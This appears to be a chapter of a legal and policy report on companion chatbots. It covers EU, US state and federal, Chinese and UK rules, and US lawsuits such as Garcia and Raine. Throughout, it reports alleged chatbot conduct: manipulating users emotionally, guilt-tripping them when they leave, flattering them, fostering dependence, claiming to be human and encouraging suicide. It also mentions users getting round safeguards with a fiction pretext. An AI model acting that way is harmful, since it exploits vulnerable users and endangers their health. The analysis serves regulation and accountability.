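An authority that relies on the AI Act or on consumer law has to argue about how a chatbot's replies affect people. Some legislators now avoid that argument by listing what a companion chatbot company must do, such as showing a notice every three hours or referring suicidal users to a helpline. A regulator can check the company's records for compliance without deciding whether the company exploited anyone. Brandstätter (2026), in *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*, reported a senior Commission official's view that such a list could also speed up enforcement under the Digital Services Act.

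### The EU KIDS Act

The Commission published that list a week later, on 17 September 2026, as part of its proposed EU KIDS Act. The act still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). It is unrelated to the KIDS Act that the US House of Representatives passed.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* page focuses on social media, where children under 15 could no longer open accounts on their own. Article 14 of the proposal covers two categories of chatbot, "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots". Roeingh points out that the same duties apply to both, so a company would gain little legally by calling its companion a homework helper.

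The user's age matters much more. Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies whose services are not aimed at children could also face new obligations. Replika is a likely example, since its maker, Luka, says the app is for adults. Luka would have to check ages properly or give everyone the version meant for children.

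Under Article 14, providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- by default, not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring;
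- not switch on a chatbot automatically or display it prominently inside a social network, video platform or game, and make it easy to opt out.

The duty about dependence is an open standard in a list of fixed duties. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Article 14 is narrower, since it allows a friendly character that is unlikely to make children dependent.

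The memory rule is much easier to check. A tester can tell the app on Monday that her dog is called Biscuit, then open a new chat on Tuesday and ask for the dog's name. The Commission's reason for the rule is that lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But memory can also protect a child. In Roeingh's example, a child disclosed suicidal thoughts the previous evening, and the chatbot needs that information the next day. The safety exception covers this case. But the provider must then keep and analyse at least some conversations to find out which matter for safety, so the rule protects privacy less than it first appears to.

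The exemption of small enterprises from monitoring is harder to defend. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A team of that size can run a companion app with very many users. Dependence develops over months, so a risk assessment before release will often miss it.

Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, empathetic replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. This gap may matter less than it seems, since the duty covers the system's behaviour whatever its cause. A provider whose training made a chatbot clingy would still have to correct it.

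### How a provider could test for dependence

A provider cannot test for dependence by reading a chatbot's replies one at a time. A chatbot does nothing obviously wrong when it tells a child that it missed them, promises always to be there and invites them to come back. Roeingh is concerned about what happens when it does this for months.

Before release, a company could simulate several weeks of conversation between its chatbot and children of different ages, because the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. It would count the replies in which the chatbot objects to the child leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or discourages other friendships. This would reveal risky behaviour, but not whether that behaviour makes real children dependent.

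After release, the provider would need to follow real users for months, with their parents' consent. It could ask whether they had tried to cut down and failed, or were seeing their friends less. It could test whether a feature was responsible by removing it for a randomly chosen half of the children and comparing the two groups. This is easier to justify than giving some children a suspect feature that they didn't already have.

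A comparison group is essential, as a French survey shows. YouGov questioned 970 people aged 11 to 17 in June 2026. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) reports that 59% of those who used AI companions spent more time on them than they would like, while 45% of those who used general-purpose AI felt the same way about it. Galissaire warns against reading either figure as evidence of addiction. Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

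Even good data would not settle how common dependence must be before a design is legally "likely" to create it. Suppose 2% of users become dependent. The company would argue that dependence is unlikely for any given child, while the regulator would argue that the design can be expected to create 20,000 cases among a million users. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the act better, but legislators could remove the doubt by writing that reading into the act.

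### Age limits and enforcement in the EU proposal

The act would not set a minimum age for using a companion chatbot. Children under 13 could use one if a parent enabled and controlled their access, but they generally could not hold social media accounts. Children aged 13 and 14 could hold restricted accounts supervised by a parent.

Parliament may want a stricter rule. MLex's *EU Parliament wants EU-wide age limit of 16 for social media* (2025) reports that one of its committees voted for a minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without parental consent. The Commission's position is closer to a report it commissioned, which recommended against unsupervised use by children under 13, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

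Many parents do not know how often their children use AI, which limits how well parental controls can work. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) favours parental controls over bans because families and children differ. Those differences are a fair reason to let parents adjust an app that is already safe, but they do little to support making parents the main safeguard.

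National authorities and the Commission's AI Office would enforce the chatbot duties through the AI Act's supervisory system. Galissaire notes that the same feature could also fall under the Digital Services Act and consumer law, so authorities would have to coordinate. Very large online platforms would face tougher procedures. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that they would have to show that their services are safe by design, submit compliance plans and undergo independent audits, and could be fined up to 6% of worldwide revenue. These procedures may not apply to a stand-alone companion app.

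The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risks, supports covering companion and general chatbots in one framework. Its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) calls for clearly defined, independently verified protections. Independent verification would be particularly useful for the duty about dependence, because a company that assesses its own product has an interest in concluding that users are attached to it rather than dependent on it.

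### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, it may cover a general assistant never sold as a companion. It excludes customer service bots, many video game characters and some smart speakers.

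The duties towards all users are modest. The operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the protocol's details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must report each year how many referrals it made.

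When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI. It must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours during continuing interactions, and it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The word "knows" gives operators a reason not to ask about age. Another California law, AB 1043, should reduce this problem from 2027 by requiring operating systems to send apps a signal of the user's age range. The law will treat a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age.

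An injured person can sue for an injunction, legal costs and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The injury must have occurred "as a result of" the violation, which is much easier to show in some cases than in others. If a suicidal user tells an app about his plans and it gives him no crisis referral because the operator has no protocol, his family can point to a specific omission at the moment he needed help. If a 15-year-old talks to an app for six hours without a reminder and becomes depressed, her parents would have to show that a reminder would have made a difference. That is harder to show if there is little evidence that reminders work.

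An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the app more. JCOTS reports that many of the advocacy groups behind the bill withdrew their support after legislators made substantial changes at the industry's request.

### New York's companion law

New York's law came first, as part of the state's 2025 budget, and took effect that November. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and carrying on a dialogue about personal matters. Replika fits this definition well. A company whose general assistant rarely asks users how they feel has a better argument that the law doesn't cover its product.

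The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user, adults included, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is due at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

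### The state laws of 2026

Of the 16 state chatbot laws enacted from January through July 2026, ten had provisions for minors. JCOTS names Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington among the states that modelled proposals on SB 243. Most combine notices and crisis protocols with other duties, such as a ban on chatbots posing as licensed medical professionals, annual safety reports, and limits on sexual content or unpredictable rewards for minors.

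The duties most relevant to exploitation are those that list manipulative tactics. Washington's House Bill 2225, which applies from January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. Its examples include simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship. Such a law would clearly cover messages like "No, you're not going" and "I exist solely for you, remember?" A breach counts as a violation of the state's consumer protection act, which allows private claims for injury to business or property. A family could therefore try to recover subscription fees, but could not claim compensation for a child's distress.

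JCOTS identifies several weaknesses in the state laws. The exemptions are so broad that they may excuse mainstream providers, and phrases such as "reasonable efforts" are unclear. No technical agency exists to clarify such phrases, and attorneys general often lack the staff to investigate.

### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Congress is considering many proposals. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for everyone else. The House's KIDS Act would require chatbots to tell users they are not human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. According to Congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the Senate bill of that name would prohibit features designed to create compulsive use when a company knows the user is a minor, and would let parents sue. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would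 require independent audits and ban advertising targeted at children.

A House bill from July 2026 is closest to the EU proposal. It would require developers to regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence, as Whitford (2026) reported for the news service MLex. None of these bills had become law when the JCOTS report came out in August.

Another bill, the CHAT Act, also has a problem with its definition. Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski point out in *Leveling Up Regulation* that it defines companion chatbots so broadly that it could cover video game characters. A studio would then have to comply even if its only such character were a shopkeeper who remembers the player's name, which is unlikely to threaten anyone's friendships.

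The SAFE BOTs Act would prevent states from passing laws on the matters it covers. Since its own notices and break reminders protect only minors, a broad reading of that provision could leave adults in New York without the notices they have now. In December 2025, the White House also tried to discourage state laws with an executive order against onerous AI legislation. The order cannot repeal state laws, and it makes an exception for child safety. JCOTS says the exception led several states to focus on minors, which may partly explain why the new laws do so little for vulnerable adults.

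### China and the United Kingdom

China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI have been in force since 15 July 2026. They prohibit services that offer minors a virtual partner or relative and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

The United Kingdom is still developing its rules. The law firm CMS reports that the government plans to keep children away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". Critics object that this may miss companion apps that foster dependence but aren't built for sex or romance. The government has also promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for minors on chatbots more widely, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*. This could cover general assistants.

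### The laws compared

| Law | Who is protected | Main duties or bans | Must intent or harm be shown? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU KIDS Act, Article 14** (proposal) | Minors, and anyone not shown to be over 18 | No simulated relationships likely to create dependence; limits on memory; risk assessment | Not intent or actual harm, but likely dependence for the first duty | AI Act authorities, including the AI Office |
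| **California SB 243** (in force) | All users, with more protection for known minors | AI notices, suicide protocol, break reminders and sexual content limits for minors | Not intent; a private claimant must show injury | Injured users; public prosecutors under the state's unfair competition law |
| **New York companion law** (in force) | All users | AI notices, crisis protocol | Neither | Attorney general |
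| **Washington HB 2225** (from January 2027) | All users, with more protection for minors | AI notices, crisis protocol, measures against manipulative techniques for minors | Not actual harm for the state; some techniques depend on design purpose; a private claimant must show economic injury | Attorney general; people with economic losses |
| **China's interim measures** (in force) | All users, with more protection for minors | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; reminder after two hours | Neither for these duties | Government regulators |

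### Whether reminders and breaks help

These laws rely heavily on reminders, but researchers have hardly tested how reminders affect people who use companion chatbots. JCOTS acknowledges that legislators are weighing the risk of doing nothing against the risk of adopting untested solutions.

A notice that a chatbot is not human helps people who believe a human is typing, but most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that repeated reminders may harm isolated people by stressing that the chatbot comforting them cannot care about them. Their argument draws on related research, and no trial of mandatory notices has yet shown this effect.

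Experiments on labels suggest that a notice may reduce comfort without reducing influence. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that people felt more heard when replies to their personal problems were written by AI than by humans, but less heard when they were told that a reply came from AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested political messages on 1,601 Americans and found that AI labels did not make the messages less persuasive. Neither experiment involved a companion that someone had known for months, so together they give reason for concern about companion chatbots but don't yet show that notices have these effects there.

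Online gambling offers a useful comparison for break reminders. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied pop-up messages shown to people who had played 1,000 slot machine games in a row. Players stopped in 0.67% of sessions after a simple message, and in 1.39% after one that also told them how unusual their behaviour was and corrected common beliefs about gambling. The better wording roughly doubled the effect, but almost everyone kept playing. Companion chatbot users might respond differently, though there is no obvious reason to expect them to be much easier to interrupt.

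The three-hour interval also poorly fits how people may use these apps. A girl who talks to her companion for 40 minutes at a time, six times a day, spends four hours with it but might never trigger a reminder. JCOTS recommends reminders every two hours for all users and a summary of time spent after each session. She might not trigger a two-hour reminder either, but she would get the summary.

Breaks might also make a chatbot safer if they started a new conversation. The text of the Youth AI Privacy Act, published by the US Congress, includes a finding that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards. A pop-up that the user can dismiss does not start a new conversation, so if breaks are meant to address this problem, the law should require them to do so.

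### Fixed duties or open standards

In the earlier example, a companion told a woman on her birthday that she would have nobody if she let her subscription end. An app could send her that message in California or New York and still comply with the companion law there, provided that it gave the required notices and had a suicide protocol. Washington's list of manipulative techniques would not protect her either, because she is an adult. She would have to rely on general consumer law, under which the message is easy to challenge because it concerns a payment.

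The main weakness of fixed duties is that a company can meet all of them while its users become more dependent, and may then cite its compliance as evidence that it acted responsibly. A fixed list also goes out of date quickly. The teaser from the farewell experiments involves no guilt, loneliness or distress, so a law that bans only appeals to those emotions would push companies towards the tactic that worked best.

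But open standards have a poor record so far. After a year, no case under Article 5 of the AI Act had been announced, whereas an attorney general can prove that a notice is missing by opening a test account and timing the conversation. A small developer can also follow a list of duties without guessing what a court will later consider manipulative. US courts generally accept compulsory factual statements more readily than restrictions on what someone may say. JCOTS says it is still unclear whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. If they do, a ban on guilt trips will be harder to defend than a required notice.

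Fixed duties work best for crisis referrals, memory settings and an easy way to cancel, because legislators can describe what they want and a tester can check it. Dependence needs an open standard, since it can arise from replies that nobody would think to ban. Article 14 of the EU proposal contains both types of rule. Its open standard would be easier to enforce if the article also required companies to give regulators the results of their tests for dependence.

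### What adults could lose

Many adults value companion chatbots, and some research finds that they relieve loneliness. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in early 2023, users described it as losing a partner. A law that forces companies to make similar changes suddenly could hurt the people it is meant to protect.

The EU proposal does not formally restrict adults, but they would have to prove their age to keep a companion that remembers them. Some will not want to give an identity document to an app that knows about their marriage or their sex life. The Commission's answer, according to Euractiv, is an age verification tool that reveals to the service only whether the user is old enough. This would remove much of the objection if companies use it. The industry group CCIA Europe told Reuters that collecting age and identity data on this scale would attract cybercriminals.

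JCOTS proposes a different compromise for Virginia. Every chatbot would start with limited flattery and no romantic features, and adults with an account could switch on the restricted features. This leaves the choice to the user, although someone already dependent may switch everything on at once.

The objection is strongest against bans on companion chatbots, on their memory, or on romance between them and adults, and very weak against a ban on guilt-tripping someone who wants to go to bed. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such replies, and an adult who enjoys talking to a chatbot loses nothing if it doesn't guilt-trip her for leaving.

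## Bringing a product liability or negligence claim in the United States

The companion chatbot statutes give injured people few ways to seek compensation. Families whose relative has died or become seriously ill therefore rely mainly on product liability and negligence, two older areas of state law that judges have developed case by case.

The company usually responds to a claim with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if everything the family alleges is true. If the judge disagrees, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The company can then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. A trial follows only if that fails too. The most detailed ruling on a companion chatbot, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was on a motion to dismiss, so the judge assumed that the mother's allegations were true and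 did not decide whether they were.

### Product or service, design or words

Strict liability applies only to products, so companies tend to argue that a chatbot is a service. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. It also counts other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible property. A companion app is intangible and runs on the company's own servers, which makes it look like a service. But the company releases one design to millions of strangers who cannot inspect it, much as a car manufacturer does.

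Whether software counts as a product can depend on what the family complains about. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in *Garcia* explains that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. In 2002, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a product claim that blamed video games, films and websites for a killing. But in 2022 a Florida court held that the Lyft app was a product, because the injured person blamed the app's distracting design rather than any idea expressed in it.

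Suppose a chatbot character told a 13-year-old boy that it loved him and wanted him all to itself. If his mother sues over those sentences, the company will compare them to dialogue in a novel. Her case is stronger if she sues because the app did not check his age, offered romantic role-play by default and gave him no way to report a character.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because its design is itself a form of expression. This objection is fair for some features. A chatbot's human mannerisms are a way of speaking, so a claim about them is partly about words. But an age check or a limit on session length would work the same way whatever the user talked about. Sycophancy falls in between, because developers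 may reward agreement on every subject, but users experience it only through what the chatbot writes.

A court can rule on each alleged defect in a complaint separately. The judge in the federal social media litigation did this in the *Order granting and denying in part*, rejecting an "all or nothing" approach. A court that did the same with a companion chatbot might let a claim about age checks continue and dismiss one about the character's affectionate tone.

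### Two tests of a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed this test in 2015 and did not require the injured person to propose a better design.

Suppose an app offers a "therapist" character, and a user tells it that she plans to hurt herself. The character stays in role and changes the subject. Jurors need no technical knowledge to decide whether an ordinary user would expect a product labeled "therapist" to be safer than that. The company would reply that a notice on the screen described the character as fictional.

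The consumer expectations test is harder to apply when people have no settled expectations. Someone who has used companion chatbots for years may expect them to be clingy, and a company should not benefit from having lowered expectations. California also restricts the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience, so a complaint about how developers trained a model would probably be too technical.

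The alternative is the risk-utility test, under which the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. Many states require the injured person to prove that one was. California is more favourable to claimants. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Pressing users to stay when they say goodbye is a good candidate for this test. The safer alternative is a neutral farewell, and Flourish's results in the farewell audit suggest that it is feasible. The company would lose some engagement, but that engagement is hardly a benefit to the user.

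The alternative design must also have been capable of preventing or reducing the injury. Making the chatbot say goodbye politely would make little difference to a boy whose illness grew out of months of romantic role-play, so his family should propose a change to the role-play, such as switching it off for minors. A family that objects to a chatbot's memory should not propose removing it altogether, since many users value it. They could propose that the app stop using painful disclosures to prolong conversations.

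### Failure to warn

A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if the company fails to warn about a risk that users would not recognise. For a companion chatbot with a long memory, that risk might be emotional dependence. Telling users "I am an AI" does not warn them about this risk. A useful warning would tell users and parents that some people find it difficult to stop using the chatbot, and describe early signs such as losing sleep or giving up friends.

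In California, even a strict liability claim for failure to warn requires proof that the risk was known, or that the company could have known of it from the science available at the time. A family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. This may be difficult if the user was already dependent, because he might have dismissed the warning and kept using the chatbot.

Parents can argue that they would have intervened if they had been warned. Goldman asks whether the mother in *Garcia* would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app. She might well have missed a warning inside a chat. But a company can also warn parents in the app store or when a child creates an account, and until August 2024 the stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over.

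### Negligence

Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so a family can bring this claim even if the court decides the chatbot is a service rather than a product. The family must show that the company owed a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm.

Suppose a company updates its companion chatbot to be more agreeable and cancels the safety tests to launch before a competitor. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula compares the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Skipping the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. If the tests cost $2 million and would have removed a 50% chance of a $10 million loss, the company saved $2 million by accepting an expected loss of $5 million. Such figures are rarely available in real cases, but jurors weigh the same considerations.

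Duty is often the first obstacle. People generally have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have custody of the person or a special relationship with them, as a hospital has with its patient. Describing a companion app as a friend or carer does not automatically create such a relationship.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, Sewell was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also to others, including one presented as a licensed therapist. Some of the conversations were sexual. A character named after Daenerys Targaryen asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women.

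Within months, he withdrew to his bedroom and left his basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. His parents sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to her at once. The character urged him to, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

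Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed a chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it in 2021 because of safety and fairness concerns. They then left and started Character Technologies. Google supplied the company with computing services and in August 2024 agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license its model and rehire the founders.

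On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the claims continue:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability, including failure to warn | Allowed | The app is a product to the extent that the claims concern its defects and not ideas or expressions within it |
| Negligence | Allowed | The defendants released an app that created a foreseeable risk, which they could control |
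| Negligence through breach of a law on simulated sexual activity with minors | Allowed | Neither side had argued the point in enough detail to settle it |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Allowed | Characters allegedly insisted they were real people, and Sewell believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | The defendants may have received Sewell's fees and data without giving adequate value in return |
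| Google's liability as a component supplier and for assisting the wrongdoing | Allowed | Google allegedly contributed the underlying technology, knew of its dangers and provided tailored services |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress on Garcia | Dismissed | The conduct involved no physical contact and was directed at Sewell, and Garcia was not present |

The wrongful death claim also continued. Garcia dropped her claims against Google's parent, Alphabet. The founders could object again to being sued in Florida once Garcia had had 90 days to gather evidence about their control of the company.

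The judge's reasoning on the product question is open to challenge. She identified design complaints about missing age checks and reporting tools, human mannerisms and the inability to filter out indecent content. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". But a chatbot's design plays some part in almost every message it produces. Another judge may want a closer link, such as evidence that an age check would have kept Sewell off the app.

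On negligence, the judge rejected the argument that control over the app amounted to custody of the boy. She relied instead on a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions against it. This helps other families because they do not have to show that the chatbot acted as a carer.

The ruling on Google could affect companion apps that rent their models from larger companies. Garcia alleged that Google built the original model, took a substantial part in integrating it into the app and knew about its risks, so the ruling does not cover everyone who supplies a model. Goldman nevertheless fears that any supplier could become strictly liable for what other developers do with its model. A supplier that sells the same standard model to thousands of developers would have a better defence than Google, which might itself have disproved the allegations at a later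 stage.

The judge refused permission for an immediate appeal on 15 July 2025 (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The parties settled in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the order. Other judges may find the order's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Raine and the later suits against OpenAI

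Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also alleged that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm, but the conversations continued. Proving this would help them show that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI already had a way to detect the danger.

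Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. In one suit, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

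OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but the plaintiffs challenge features that make it act like a companion. In a memorandum published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they list persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI designed these features to foster psychological dependency.

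In several cases involving adults, the user had told the chatbot about a vulnerability. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). In October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued over what they describe as AI-induced psychosis. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT exploited Hill's longing to communicate with someone who had died.

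The same firm represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and led him to see life as suffering. His lawyers stress that he had no history of mental illness. This distinguishes his case from those in which OpenAI can point to an earlier diagnosis, but it could also help the company argue that there was no sign he was at risk.

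Some claimants never used the chatbot. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). Strict liability can cover bystanders whose injury was foreseeable, and Adams had not agreed to any terms of use. Victims of shootings have also sued. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports allegations, which OpenAI disputes, that its public relations officials overruled a recommendation to report a future attacker's account. The shooting cases depend more on the company's duty to alert others than on any emotional bond with the chatbot.

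Google faces similar claims over its chatbot Gemini. A North Carolina couple sued in 2026 after their 13-year-old daughter used it on a school laptop. They say she developed a life-threatening obsession and Gemini coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The case has moved to federal court in California. It may test how far a company can rely on an account holder's acceptance of its terms when a school gave a child access to the product.

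### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, that would eliminate the strict liability claims but not the negligence claims.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, the company also denied causing Adam's death and attributed it partly to misuse of ChatGPT. It cited its terms, which prohibit minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

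Misuse is a weak defense if the company could foresee it. Someone who uses a product as a confidant may well confide suicidal thoughts, and a teenager may well ignore an age rule that nobody enforces. The defense is stronger when a user deliberately tricks the chatbot, for example by claiming to be writing a novel. The family would reply that a reasonable developer should expect that trick and test for it. A jury might also reduce the compensation because of the user's own conduct without rejecting the claim.

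The terms of use give a chatbot company limited protection. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, as Garcia did on her son's behalf. Under the Restatement, a seller of new products cannot use a disclaimer to avoid strict liability for physical injury to a consumer. The terms may matter more in an adult's negligence claim, where some states enforce waivers.

A user's earlier illness mainly affects causation, but it can also help the claimant. If he described years of depression to a chatbot with a memory, the company's system had information that called for more care. The referrals to crisis services are probably OpenAI's most persuasive point. They show that the safeguards worked some of the time, although a jury would also want to know what the chatbot wrote between referrals.

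### What the courts have decided so far

| Date | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | *Garcia*, federal court in Florida | Most claims may continue |
| 15 July 2025 | *Garcia* | No immediate appeal |
| 3 February 2026 | *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco | Twelve suits, including *Raine*, will proceed together |
| April 2026 | The Adams killer's estate v. OpenAI, federal court in California | The case may continue alongside the state proceedings |
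| August 2026 | *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | Appointment of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers |

No decision in the OpenAI cases concerns the merits. OpenAI supported coordinating the state cases, while the Raines and the Adams estate opposed it. Coordination avoids conflicting rulings and repeated document requests, but it can delay a family that sued early. The February order paused most steps until a new judge took over.

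In the April ruling, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a separate suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and harm to others. A claimant should therefore look for evidence that the company knew about the particular danger involved, such as delusions or dependence, and not just that it knew chatbots could be harmful.

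By 1 December 2026, the coordinated proceedings before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, none of which appears to have reached trial. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

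### The free speech defence

The First Amendment restricts government interference with speech, and a court order to pay damages can count as interference. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that users have a right to receive a chatbot's output. The judge accepted that the company could assert this right on its users' behalf. But at that stage she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

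She wanted the defendants to explain why words assembled by a language model express anything. Comparing chatbots to video games was not enough, she found, because games are protected for the ideas they communicate through characters, plot and dialogue. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI system.

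Goldman calls the ruling clearly wrong because stringing words together is speech, and adds that Barrett's remarks were not binding law. The free speech organisation FIRE similarly argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that speech does not lose protection just because the speaker uses new technology.

A chatbot's sentences are probably speech in the ordinary sense, as the critics argue, and many users plainly want to read them, but this would not defeat every claim. Companies are liable for false advertising, for example, even though it is speech. Courts have disagreed about whether people can be punished for encouraging a suicide. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld a woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept its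 ban on assisting it. A chatbot that urges one user to die is closer to these cases than to a novel that thousands of strangers read.

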